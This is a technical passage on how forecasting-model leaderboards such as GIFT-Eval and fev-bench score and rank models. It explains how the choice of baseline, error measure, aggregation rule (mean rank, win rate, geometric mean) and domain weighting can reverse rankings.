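| Dataset | TimesFM-2.5, MASE | Seasonal naive, MASE | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, weekly | 2.45 | 4.33 | 0.57 |
| Port activity, daily | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, weekly | 1.43 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, daily | 3.36 | 3.58 | 0.94 |
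| Cryptocurrency prices, daily | 6.56 | 6.30 | 1.04 |

Influenza has a much higher MASE than the weekly COVID-19 data, but its normalised error is lower because the baseline does so badly on influenza. A reader who sees only normalised errors would conclude that influenza is easier to forecast.

The baseline can be so weak that beating it means little. On daily port activity, TimesFM-2.5's normalised CRPS is 0.18, which corresponds to an error 82% below the baseline's. But the baseline's CRPS works out at about 3.4. Even a useless forecast of zero activity every day would have a CRPS of 1, about 70% below the baseline's.

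The choice of baseline also changes how difficult a whole domain looks. Aksu and colleagues report results for a plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value regardless of season. Dividing by this forecast's average error instead shows roughly how difficult the domains would look against that baseline. The figures are CRPS for the large version of Moirai.

| Domain | Relative to seasonal naive | Relative to plain naive (approximate) |
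|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Sales | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Transport | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Healthcare | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Economics | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Cloud computing | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Moirai's forecasts are the same in both columns, but transport moves from third place to first and sales drops from second to fourth. Traffic follows a strong daily cycle, so the last value is a poor forecast and the value from the same time yesterday is a good one.

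The second division can't change the models' ranking within one task, because it divides every model's error by the same number. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the overall ranking either if the results are averaged over tasks with a geometric mean.

### Which forecast scores best

The best point forecast, a single number, depends on the error measure, even when the exact probability of every outcome is known. Shchur and colleagues cite Kolassa's *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) for this argument. They conclude that combining conflicting measures in one task makes the forecaster's goal unclear.

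Suppose a shop sells one unit of a product on 40% of days, two units on 30% and nine units on 30%, in no predictable order. The table gives the expected error of three constant forecasts.

| Forecast | MAPE | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | **42%** | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 units (median) | 63% | **2.5** | 3.9 |
| 3.7 units (mean) | 151% | 3.2 | **3.5** |

MAPE favours low forecasts because the error of a forecast that is too low can't exceed 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. MASE divides the absolute error by a constant, so the forecast that minimises it is the median. If daily sales average 3.7 units but the median is much lower, a shop that orders the median every day will stock far less than it sells in total.

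The same property explains why flat forecasts can score well. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that misses the distinct spikes in a series but still gets a good MASE of 0.66. Suppose a server's load is 10 in most hours but rises to 60 in one hour out of eight, at an unpredictable time. A flat forecast of 10 has an average error of 6.25. A forecast that includes the spike but places it an hour late is wrong in two hours out of eight, so its average error is 12.5. The flat forecast scores better, although an engineer who has to prevent overloads would learn more from the forecast with the spike.

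Quantiles solve part of the problem. If each hour has a one-in-eight chance of a spike, the best 0.9 quantile is 60, so a model scores better if its forecast accounts for the risk. But if spikes occur in only one hour out of 12, the probability is below 10% and the best value for all nine standard quantiles is 10, so accounting for spikes doesn't improve the score. Benchmarks could add a level such as 0.99, although they would need many test windows to score forecasts of rare events reliably.

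Qiao and colleagues recommend looking at plots of the forecasts as well as the scores, and plan to add measures suited to particular applications.

### Which models change places

On fev-bench, the eight leading models rank in the same order by win rate on MASE and SQL. The two rankings first differ at ninth place. The table gives win rates, with each model's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Model | Type | MASE | SQL |
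|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | Foundation model | 53.6% (9) | 48.0% (10) |
| CatBoost | Decision trees | 52.4% (10) | 34.4% (15) |
| LightGBM | Decision trees | 49.4% (11) | 31.8% (17) |
| Statistical ensemble | Classical | 47.7% (12) | 45.5% (12) |
| TFT | Deep learning | 45.7% (13) | 51.4% (9) |
| PatchTST | Deep learning | 41.3% (14) | 45.9% (11) |
| DeepAR | Deep learning | 38.6% (15) | 44.2% (13) |

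Both decision-tree models beat all three deep learning models on MASE but lose to all three on SQL. CatBoost's error is 23.7% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's on MASE and 23.0% lower on SQL, while TFT's is 20.5% lower on MASE and 32.2% lower on SQL. CatBoost falls behind on SQL because the deep learning models estimate uncertainty better, which matters little to someone who needs only a point forecast.

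The choice of error measure also changes which model ranks second. By skill score, TimesFM-2.5 is second on MASE, with 30.2% to TiRex's 30.0%, but TiRex is second on SQL, with 42.6% to TimesFM-2.5's 42.2%. Chronos-2 leads clearly on both.

TIME shows a similar pattern. The top seven of its 12 models are in the same order by mean rank on MASE and on CRPS. Below them, Sundial is ninth on MASE and 11th on CRPS, while the original Moirai is last on MASE and tenth on CRPS. The two metrics' rankings differ more on individual datasets. On daily port activity, Chronos-2 ranks first by MASE and seventh by CRPS, although the leading models' errors there differ by only a few per cent.

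In the original GIFT-Eval comparison, different models won on MAPE and CRPS in four of the seven domains. In transport, N-BEATS, a deep learning model, had the lowest MAPE, but its CRPS was 34% higher than that of the base version of Moirai, which had the lowest CRPS. The set-up may explain both results. Aksu and colleagues let the tuning procedure choose N-BEATS's training objective from three options, including MAPE. For models that couldn't produce a distribution, presumably including N-BEATS, they used the point forecast as the only sample, which makes all the quantiles equal.

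## Turning many task scores into one ranking

Scoring every model on every task produces a table with one row per task and one column per model. A leaderboard needs one number per model, so its operators have to average each column, using either the model's errors or its rank on each task. GIFT-Eval sorts models by mean rank, fev-bench by win rate and TIME by a geometric mean of errors. All three weight every task equally, although an operator could instead weight tasks by domain.

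### Averaging relative errors

The simplest way to combine a model's relative errors, meaning its errors divided by the baseline's, is the arithmetic mean:

arithmetic mean = (1/R) · Σ E_r / B_r

where R is the number of tasks, E_r the model's error on task r and B_r the baseline's. With this rule, the choice of baseline can decide the winner. Suppose model A has an error of 2 on each of two tasks, while model B has errors of 1 and 4.

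| Baseline's errors | A's relative errors | B's relative errors | A's mean | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.25 | **1.00** |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 2 | **1.00** | 1.25 |

Both rows use the same forecasts. With the first baseline, one unit of error on the first task, where B is the better model, counts four times as much as one unit on the second. With the second baseline, a unit of error counts the same on both tasks.

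The geometric mean multiplies the relative errors and takes the R-th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

geometric mean = exp( (1/R) · Σ log(E_r / B_r) ) = (geometric mean of E) / (geometric mean of B)

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the baseline's errors contribute the same factor to every model's score. Changing the baseline therefore rescales all the scores equally and can't change their order. In the example, A and B tie under any baseline, because √(2 · 2) and √(1 · 4) are both 2. Halving the error on one task offsets doubling it on another. Shchur and colleagues cite Fleming and Wallace's *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) for this argument.

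The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the relative errors, so both give the same ranking. Before averaging, fev-bench limits each relative error to between 0.01 and 100. Without the lower limit, a single forecast with zero error would make the whole mean zero. The choice of baseline can affect the ranking only if a relative error reaches one of these limits.

### Why mean rank, win rate and Elo agree

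A model's mean rank is its place on each task, averaged over tasks. Its win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, counting a tie as half a win. Shchur and colleagues prove that the two measures always put the models in the same order.

With M models, each model has M − 1 opponents on a task. A model in place k has lost to k − 1 of them, so it has won a share of 1 − (k − 1)/(M − 1). If models tie, each gets the average of the places they occupy, and the formula still holds. Averaging over all tasks gives

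win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (M − 1)

A lower mean rank always means a higher win rate. In fev-bench's published comparison of 21 models, Chronos-2's win rate of 91.4% corresponds to a mean rank of 2.7, and TiRex's 83.3% corresponds to 4.3. Shchur and colleagues prefer win rates because they stay between 0% and 100% regardless of the number of models and also work for a single pair of models.

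Elo scores, familiar from chess, come from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a score θ and assumes that the chance of model j beating model k is

P(j beats k) = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ_k − θ_j)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The evaluator chooses the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. With these scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

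If model j has a higher score than model k, the formula gives j a better chance than k of beating any other model, and a better than even chance of beating k itself. The formula therefore predicts more wins for j than for k. Since each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, j also has the higher win rate.

The argument requires that every model has run on every task. On a live benchmark, one model might have won 80% of its comparisons against only weak competitors, while another won 60% against strong ones. The Elo score accounts for opponents' strength, so it can rank the second model higher. The live benchmark TS-Arena ranks models by a rating of this general kind, but Sikder and Pillutla could not reproduce its order because its operators haven't published the update formula.

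### What ranks leave out

A model gets the same rank whether it beats the next one by 0.1% or 50%. For probabilistic forecasts on fev-bench, ignoring the margin matters most for AutoETS, a classical method, and LightGBM, which uses decision trees.

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoETS | **33.0%** | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | **21.0%** |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

AutoETS wins slightly more often than LightGBM, but its average error is 60% higher. Its win rate is also well above that of the seasonal naive forecast, although its average error is 27% higher. This high average error seems to come mainly from its estimates of uncertainty, because its point forecasts have a slightly positive skill score of 2.3%.

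A very large error on a single task can't explain the gap, because fev-bench caps relative errors at 100. AutoETS would have to reach that cap on about ten of the 100 tasks if it matched LightGBM on the rest. More probably, it has large but less extreme errors on more tasks. A company that produces thousands of forecasts without checking them would be better off with LightGBM here, regardless of the win rates.

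The top three models on fev-bench are in the same order by win rate and by skill score. TabPFN-TS is sixth by win rate and fourth by skill score, so it wins less often than FlowState and Toto but has a lower average error. FlowState is fourth by win rate and sixth by skill score.

Ranks are even coarser when there are few tasks. The documentation of *fev*, the software library behind fev-bench, includes a sample leaderboard of four classical methods. AutoTheta and AutoARIMA tie with a win rate of 66.7%, although their skill scores are 12.6% and 11.3%. The win rates are consistent with a test on three tasks, in which each model would have only nine comparisons.

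The top entry on GIFT-Eval depends on whether scores are combined by mean rank or geometric mean. In September 2026, the agentic system STRIDE w/ Synapse was first by mean rank on MASE, while another agentic system, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent, was first by geometric mean. Sikder and Pillutla also found one entry that was 43rd by mean rank and seventh by geometric mean, and two others whose positions under the two rules differed by 21 and 15 places.

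Crowding can produce differences this large. Suppose 30 entries have nearly equal errors on a task. An entry whose error is 1% higher than theirs ranks below all 30, but its geometric mean barely changes. If the same entry cuts its error by 30% on another task, where it was already close to first, it rises only a place or two on that task, but its geometric mean improves a lot.

### GIFT-Eval's switch from CRPS to MASE

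The operator also has to choose the error measure used to compute the ranks. In the original GIFT-Eval comparison, Aksu and colleagues ranked the models by CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution. They used ranks so that no single dataset would skew the result. The leaderboard sorted models by this mean rank until 5 August 2025.

On that date, Aksu and colleagues added a second rank based on MASE, which scores only the point forecast, and a column for test data leakage. They said that independent groups had asked for fairer comparisons and that visitors could now sort by either rank. The default order also changed. The leaderboard code from September 2025, which appears in idevede's proposed change *ADD tempo ensemble*, puts entries without declared leakage first and then sorts by MASE rank.

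Since then, a model has been able to reach the top of the default list without estimating uncertainty well. Switching the ranking metric can change a model's place substantially, as it does for CatBoost on fev-bench. It did not change the leader on GIFT-Eval in September 2026, when STRIDE w/ Synapse was first on both ranks.

### How a new entry can reverse two others

Mean ranks depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two, so A has a mean rank of 1.4 and B has 1.6. If a third model, C, comes last on the three tasks A won and finishes between B and A on the other two, A's mean rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, which puts B ahead of A.

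| Model | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1 | 2 | **1.4** |
| B, before C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C joins | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C joins | 2 | 1 | **1.6** |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although the results for A and B haven't changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. C beats A on two tasks and never beats B, so adding it lowers only A's standing. The order also reverses by win rate, with A staying at 60% while B rises from 40% to 70% because it beats C on every task.

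C could simply be a copy of B with slightly larger errors, since such a copy would finish directly behind B on every task, as C does. B's developers could therefore take first place by also submitting a slightly worse version of their own model. Similar entries can be innocent too, since many developers release a model in several sizes.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace this weakness to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only the tasks' rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

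- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- No single task determines the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Mean rank and win rate meet the first three conditions, so they must fail the fourth. Elo scores also fail it, because they rank the models in the same order as win rate when every model has run on every task. The theorem doesn't cover the geometric mean, because the geometric mean uses the size of the errors.

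One might hope to avoid the problem by comparing models only in pairs, since A's 60% win rate against B doesn't change when C joins. fev-bench publishes such pairwise win rates. But they don't always add up to a ranking, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows:

| Tasks | Order of the three models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 5 to 7 | Y, Z, X |
| 8 and 9 | Z, X, Y |

In an example from Zhang and Hardt, model X beats model Y on six of nine tasks, Y beats model Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so each model loses to one of the others on most tasks. By overall win rate, X and Y tie with ten wins each. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model that finishes directly behind Y on every task, which puts Y ahead of X by 19 wins to 16.

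### Reversals on four leaderboards

Sikder and Pillutla checked how often this happens in practice with a tool called Vernier. They replayed the history of four leaderboards one update at a time, skipping updates that changed the tasks. At each update, they counted the pairs that switched order among models that had been in the top ten and whose own files had not changed.

| Leaderboard | Rule | Updates | Updates with a reversal | Reversed pairs |
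|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Mean rank on MASE | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| TIME | Mean rank on MASE | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | Mean rank | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| fev-bench | Win rate | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 226 | 31 | 43 |

Chronos Benchmark II is an older Amazon suite with 27 tasks. The geometric mean produced no reversals on any of the four suites, and it can't produce any, because a model's score depends only on its own errors and the baseline's.

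Visitors to the leaderboards would have missed some of the 43 reversals. TIME sorts by a geometric mean and shows the MASE rank in a separate column. Four of the 20 GIFT-Eval reversals date from before 5 August 2025, while that leaderboard still sorted by CRPS. Chronos Benchmark II includes results from models that had trained on the test data. When Sikder and Pillutla replaced those results with Chronos-Bolt's, four of that benchmark's eight reversals remained.

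When GIFT-Eval added three entries from unrelated organisations on 7 September 2026, three older entries completely reversed their order. A model's mean rank rises by the average number of new entries that beat it per task, which is how the last column is calculated.

| Entry | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Comparisons lost to the newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | **20.59** | 22.24 | 55% |
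| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 | 49% |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | **22.15** | 43% |

The three older entries were within 0.3 places of each other, so a modest difference in how they did against the newcomers was enough to reverse their order. On fev-bench in October 2026, ChakraTS was second with a win rate of 85.4% and TimesFM-3 was third with 85.3%. The two swapped places after a small model, timeh2o-v1-tiny, joined the leaderboard. On GIFT-Eval, two versions of one vendor's model, RacineCast-1 and RacineCast-1-NC, swapped places on 31 July 2026 and swapped back a week later.

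Sikder and Pillutla also altered the list of entries. They removed the 121 GIFT-Eval entries outside the top ten one at a time, and the order of the top ten changed in 28 cases. Adding a copy of an entry with every error multiplied by 1.000001 changed that order in 42 of 128 cases. fev-bench was more stable. Removing an entry changed its top ten in 2 of 30 cases, and adding a near-copy did so in 8 of 40.

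Reversals like these affect models whose scores are very close, and the datasets may not provide enough evidence to rank them. Someone choosing a forecasting model would lose little by picking either one. The effect matters more when developers advertise their place in the ranking, because other people's submissions can change it.

### When one dataset dominates the geometric mean

The main argument for ranks is that they limit the influence of any one task. On a leaderboard with 128 entries and 97 tasks, going from first to last on one task changes the mean rank by at most 127/97, or about 1.3 places. Relative errors have no natural limit. fev-bench restricts them to a fixed range, but going from the bottom of that range to the top on a single task would still raise a model's average error by almost 10%.

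Large differences on a few tasks can therefore outweigh small ones on many. Under the geometric mean, a model with half its rival's error on one task can have errors 1% higher on each of 69 others and still rank above it. A model with errors 10% lower than its rival's on GIFT-Eval's eight solar tasks can have errors 0.9% higher on each of the other 89 tasks and still rank above it.

Sikder and Pillutla measured this concentration on GIFT-Eval. For each of the 45 pairs of models in the top ten, they estimated how much the gap between the two varies across datasets and how much of that variance comes from a single dataset.

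| | Geometric mean | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of the largest dataset | 61% | 31% |
| GIFT-Eval pairs with one dataset above half | 28 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| TIME pairs with one dataset above half | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

Solar is most often the dominant dataset on GIFT-Eval, and in the most extreme pair one dataset accounts for 93% of the variance. This supports the benchmark's original reason for using ranks. A lead in the geometric mean may come largely from solar forecasts, which are a weak basis for choosing a model to forecast hospital admissions.

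Sikder and Pillutla still recommend a rule that doesn't depend on the other entries. They suggest that leaderboards using such a rule also publish, for each comparison, the largest share of variance that comes from any single source. Readers could then see when a lead depends largely on one dataset, whereas they can't tell from a mean rank that it depends on which other models were entered.

Publishing both kinds of score, as fev-bench does, is probably the most useful option. The lead on GIFT-Eval depends on which kind is used, while Chronos-2 leads fev-bench by both win rate and skill score.

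### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt argue that testing models on varied tasks makes their ranking less stable. If model A beats model B on every task, A stays ahead under mean rank whatever other models are added, and under average error however the tasks are weighted. Such changes can reverse their order only when A is better on some tasks and B on others, and cross-domain benchmarks include different kinds of tasks because the better model may differ between them.

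One study measured diversity and sensitivity on 18 existing benchmarks for language and image models. Its diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, it searched for the largest change possible in the overall ranking without changing the order of the existing models on any task.

For the 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt started with the top 20% of models and searched for other models whose addition most changed the order of that group. The other seven benchmarks average the scores themselves, so for these they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task and reduces the task's influence on the average. The table shows three of these seven, all of which test language models.

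| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the ranking |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the ranking |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the ranking |

Diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. These figures presumably include the two artificial benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt added for comparison, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which would strengthen the correlation. The changes are also worst cases found by an optimisation procedure, so everyday updates should change the rankings less. Sikder and Pillutla's replay is better evidence of how often ordinary submissions reorder a forecasting leaderboard.

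The experiment with random answers has a counterpart in forecasting that affects the geometric mean. Suppose model A's error on a task is 1 and model B's is twice as large, at 2. If the series contained more unpredictable noise, both errors might rise by 8, to 9 and 10. A would still win, but B's error would be only 11% larger, so the task would have much less influence on the overall score. Mean ranks would not change. The geometric mean removes the dependence on other entries, but it makes each task's weight depend on the ratio between the models' errors.

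### Models that fail on a task

Some models crash or run out of time on certain tasks, which leaves gaps in the table. Shchur and colleagues fill each gap with the seasonal naive forecast's error on that task, because skipping failed tasks would give a better average to a model that failed on the hardest ones.

| Model | Failed tasks | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical ensemble | 4 | Exceeded six hours on a task |
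| AutoARIMA | 4 | Exceeded six hours on a task |
| AutoETS | 3 | Exceeded six hours on a task |
| DeepAR | 3 | Invalid numbers during training |
| TabPFN-TS | 1 | Ran out of memory |

This penalizes good models. The statistical ensemble's skill score is 20.7%, but it would be about 21.5% if the ensemble had done as well on the four failed tasks as on the others. Its win rate would rise from 45.5% to roughly 46.6%, just above PatchTST's 45.9%, so the treatment of failures may have lowered its rank by one place. The result also depends on the computer, since a faster one might have finished within the six-hour limit.

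The same rule can help a poor model, because crashing on a task gives it a better score than finishing with five times the baseline's error. AutoETS does worse than the seasonal naive forecast on average, so its three failures probably raised its skill score from about −27.7% to −26.8%.

On leaked tasks, fev-bench substitutes Chronos-Bolt's scores, and on failed tasks it substitutes those of the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-Bolt is much more accurate, so a failure lowers a good model's overall score more than leakage does. The failure count leaves out some partial failures. When a deep learning model has too little data to train on in a test window, the evaluation code uses the seasonal naive forecast for that window and doesn't record a failure.

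GIFT-Eval requires a result for every task and no missing values in the forecasts, so a developer whose model can't handle a dataset has to find a substitute forecast. Two entries with the same weakness can get different scores because their developers chose different substitutes, and the submission form has no field for reporting the substitution.

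## What averages by domain show and hide

An overall score can't show where a model does well. In the original 2024 GIFT-Eval comparison, the deep learning model Crossformer came first on 16 of the 97 tasks, more than any of the other 20 models, but last on all six economic tasks. Its overall mean rank of 13.62 shows neither result. Aksu and colleagues therefore also averaged the results by domain, horizon, frequency and number of variates.

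Aksu and colleagues' tables are out of date, but they make a good example because the top two models had close mean ranks and different strengths. PatchTST, a deep learning model that the team trained and tuned separately for each task, came first with a mean rank of 5.72. Moirai-Large, a foundation model that the team had pretrained without the test data, came second with 5.99. The ranks are based on CRPS, and lower is better.

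### Five leaders in seven domains

| Domain | Tasks | PatchTST | Moirai-Large | Best model in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32 | 5.75 | **5.38** | Moirai-Large |
| Cloud computing | 20 | **3.95** | 8.35 | PatchTST |
| Nature | 15 | 7.27 | **4.13** | Moirai-Large |
| Transport | 15 | **5.80** | 6.67 | TFT (4.80) |
| Economics | 6 | 6.67 | **3.17** | Moirai-Large |
| Healthcare | 5 | 8.60 | **8.00** | Chronos, largest version (4.20) |
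| Sales | 4 | **3.25** | 5.25 | TimesFM (2.75) |
| All | 97 | **5.72** | 5.99 | PatchTST |

PatchTST ranks first overall but leads only one domain, cloud computing. Moirai-Large beats it in four of the seven domains. PatchTST still ranks higher overall because its lead in cloud computing is more than four places and that domain has a fifth of the tasks.

This breakdown is useful to someone who works in one field. TimesFM has the best mean rank in sales, but in cloud computing its mean rank is 13.90, and only four classical methods do worse. A retailer and a cloud operator could reasonably choose different models from the same benchmark.

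### Recalculating the ranking with other weights

A model's overall mean rank is a weighted average of its mean ranks in the domains:

overall mean rank = Σ w_g · r_g, summed over domains g

where r_g is the model's mean rank in domain g and w_g is the domain's weight. GIFT-Eval gives every task the same weight, so a domain's weight is its share of the tasks, which is 33% for energy and 4% for sales. If every domain had the same weight instead, each would count for 14.3%, and one sales task would count as much as eight energy tasks.

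The published ranks are enough to recalculate the result. The table includes the top five models by GIFT-Eval's own rule, plus TimesFM.

| Model | Tasks equal | Domains equal | Tasks equal, without cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **5.72** | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Moirai-Large | 5.99 | **5.85** | **5.38** |
| iTransformer | 6.37 | 6.64 | 6.86 |
| TFT | 6.76 | 7.08 | 6.97 |
| Moirai-Base | 7.57 | 9.41 | 7.13 |
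| TimesFM | 8.55 | 7.34 | 7.16 |

With equal domain weights, Moirai-Large moves ahead of PatchTST by 0.05 places. That is practically a tie, so the recalculation removes PatchTST's lead without establishing a new winner. Moirai-Large leads clearly when the cloud computing domain is removed, but PatchTST stays ahead when any one of the other six domains is removed.

The two models would tie if cloud computing had a weight of about 15.5% and the other tasks shared the rest equally, but its actual weight is 20.6%. If Aksu and colleagues had included five or six fewer cloud tasks with similar results, the two models would have tied.

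The changes are larger lower in the ranking. With equal domain weights, TimesFM rises from ninth to fifth and Moirai-Base falls from fifth to tenth. Moirai-Base does badly in economics and healthcare, with mean ranks of 15.50 and 15.80. These two domains have only 11 tasks in total but get two sevenths of the weight when domains count equally.

### Two sources of cloud data with opposite results

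The cloud computing average combines the BizITObs monitoring data and the Bitbrains data centre workloads. The results for individual tasks show that the two models do very differently on these two sources.

| Source | Tasks | PatchTST | Moirai-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BizITObs, ten-second data | 6 | **5.00** | 14.17 |
| BizITObs, five-minute and hourly data | 6 | **2.00** | 10.00 |
| Bitbrains | 8 | 4.63 | **2.75** |
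| All cloud computing | 20 | **3.95** | 8.35 |

PatchTST beats Moirai-Large on all 12 BizITObs tasks but loses to it on seven of the eight Bitbrains tasks. Moirai-Large's average of 8.35 is therefore far from its typical result on either source.

The ten-second tasks matter most. They use two datasets, whose series each have about 8,800 observations, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026). At ten-second intervals, each series spans just over one day, and the test windows cover at most the last 3 hours and 20 minutes.

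PatchTST's first place in the whole benchmark depends on these six tasks, which contain only a few hours of monitoring data. Its lead over Moirai-Large, summed over tasks, is 55 places on these six but only 26 places on all 97. Without the six tasks, Moirai-Large would lead with a mean rank of 5.45 to PatchTST's 5.77.

### Groups with only a few tasks

Moirai-Large has a mean rank of 1.00 on both yearly and quarterly data in GIFT-Eval, but each of these averages covers only one task, taken from the M4 competition. On the quarterly task, Moirai-Large's error is only about 1% lower than that of Auto-Theta, a classical method. The small and base versions of Moirai rank 13th and 20th out of 21 on the same task. The M4 quarterly data has 24,000 series, so a few odd series can't explain the result, but it still comes from only one collection.

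One task can also decide which of two models leads in a domain of five tasks. In healthcare, Moirai-Large has a better average rank than PatchTST, 8.00 against 8.60. It ranks fourth on the COVID-19 deaths task, where PatchTST ranks twelfth. On the other four tasks, PatchTST has the better average rank, 7.75 against 9.00.

In sales, which has four tasks, the leader depends on the measure. TFT has the lowest average CRPS, just below TimesFM's, but its mean rank is 8.00 and TimesFM's is 2.75. A retailer who saw only the average error would pick TFT, but its average is lowest because it has by far the lowest error on car parts. On the other three tasks, it ranks about tenth on average.

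One task can distort a model's average error even in a large domain. In energy, which has 32 tasks, the average CRPS of AutoETS, another classical method, is 4 × 10²³ times the seasonal naive forecast's. Almost all of this comes from the 30-day forecast of hourly electricity consumption, where its error is 10²⁵ times the baseline's. The individual results show that Aksu and colleagues used arithmetic means in these tables, so a single failed forecast can determine a model's average error in a domain, but not its mean rank.

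### How the groups overlap

Aksu and colleagues also use their tables to explain why models succeed or fail. They suggest, for example, that foundation models are less suited to high-frequency data because it is noisier. Such explanations are hard to test on GIFT-Eval because the same few domains contain most of the high-frequency, long-horizon and multivariate tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Medium or long horizon | Multivariate | Interval under one hour |
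|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Cloud computing | 20 | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Nature | 15 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Transport | 15 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Economics, healthcare and sales | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 97 | 42 | 43 | 36 |

Every cloud computing task is multivariate, and these tasks make up nearly half of all multivariate tasks. A comparison of multivariate with univariate tasks is therefore partly a comparison of cloud computing with other fields, which statisticians call confounding. Frequency and horizon are also confounded, because no dataset sampled daily or less often has a medium or long horizon.

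In extreme cases, confounding leads to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a model has these mean ranks in two domains:

| Domain | High-frequency data | Low-frequency data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | **4.0** (2 tasks) | 5.0 (8 tasks) |
| Cloud computing | **10.0** (8 tasks) | 11.0 (2 tasks) |
| Both together | 8.8 | **6.2** |

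Within each domain, the model ranks better on high-frequency data. When the domains are combined, it appears to rank worse on it, because most of the high-frequency tasks come from the domain where the model does badly at any frequency.

If two models ran on the same tasks and one has the better mean rank in every domain, it also has the better overall mean under any weights, so the paradox can't reverse their order. It can still mislead readers about which kind of data suits a model, and it can affect comparisons between models that ran on different tasks, as on a live benchmark.

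### Checking three explanations

The 12 BizITObs tasks might be causing the pattern, so the table repeats the comparison between PatchTST and Moirai-Large without them to check for confounding.

| Group | Tasks | PatchTST | Moirai-Large | Tasks without BizITObs | PatchTST | Moirai-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 55 | 6.87 | **5.40** | 51 | 7.20 | **4.88** |
| Medium and long horizon | 42 | **4.21** | 6.76 | 34 | **4.29** | 5.50 |
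| Univariate | 54 | 6.28 | **5.44** | 54 | 6.28 | **5.44** |
| Multivariate | 43 | **5.02** | 6.67 | 31 | 5.61 | **4.58** |
| Interval under one hour | 36 | **4.92** | 6.17 | 27 | 5.19 | **4.37** |
| Hourly | 31 | **4.97** | 6.55 | 28 | **5.32** | 5.79 |
| Daily or slower | 30 | 7.47 | **5.20** | 30 | 7.47 | **5.20** |

The right-hand columns, which leave out BizITObs, show which patterns depend on that source. The patterns for multivariate data and for intervals under an hour reverse without it, while the one for horizon remains. The columns aren't evidence that Moirai-Large is the better model, because removing a source on which it did badly is bound to help it.

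Comparing results on the same record at two frequencies better isolates the effect of frequency. GIFT-Eval includes ten records at both an hourly and a finer frequency. The table gives the two models' ranks on five of them for 48-step forecasts.

| Record | Finer interval | PatchTST, finer | Moirai-Large, finer | PatchTST, hourly | Moirai-Large, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15 minutes | 7 | **4** | 9 | **6** |
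| First transformer (ETT1) | 15 minutes | 3 | **1** | **1** | 9 |
| BizITObs L2C | 5 minutes | **1** | 2 | **2** | 18 |
| Bitbrains fast storage | 5 minutes | 9 | **1** | **1** | 11 |
| Bitbrains rnd | 5 minutes | 4 | **1** | 6 | **1** |

For all five records, Moirai-Large ranks no worse on the finer version than on the hourly version, so this comparison provides no evidence that finer data is harder for foundation models. The comparison is imperfect because 48 steps cover four or 12 hours in the finer data and two days in the hourly data. Over all 12 tasks with five-minute data, Moirai-Large has the best mean rank of the 21 models.

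On the ten-second data, though, all the foundation models do worse than PatchTST. Possible reasons are noise and a lack of similar training data. Of the 88 datasets in the corpus used to pretrain Moirai, only two have intervals under a minute, and each is a single series. Auto-Theta comes first on all six ten-second tasks, which Aksu and colleagues take as a sign that it captures rapid trends well. But its mean rank is 16.67 on five-minute data and 19.67 on ten-minute data, so its success probably has more to do with the two ten-second datasets themselves than with their high frequency.

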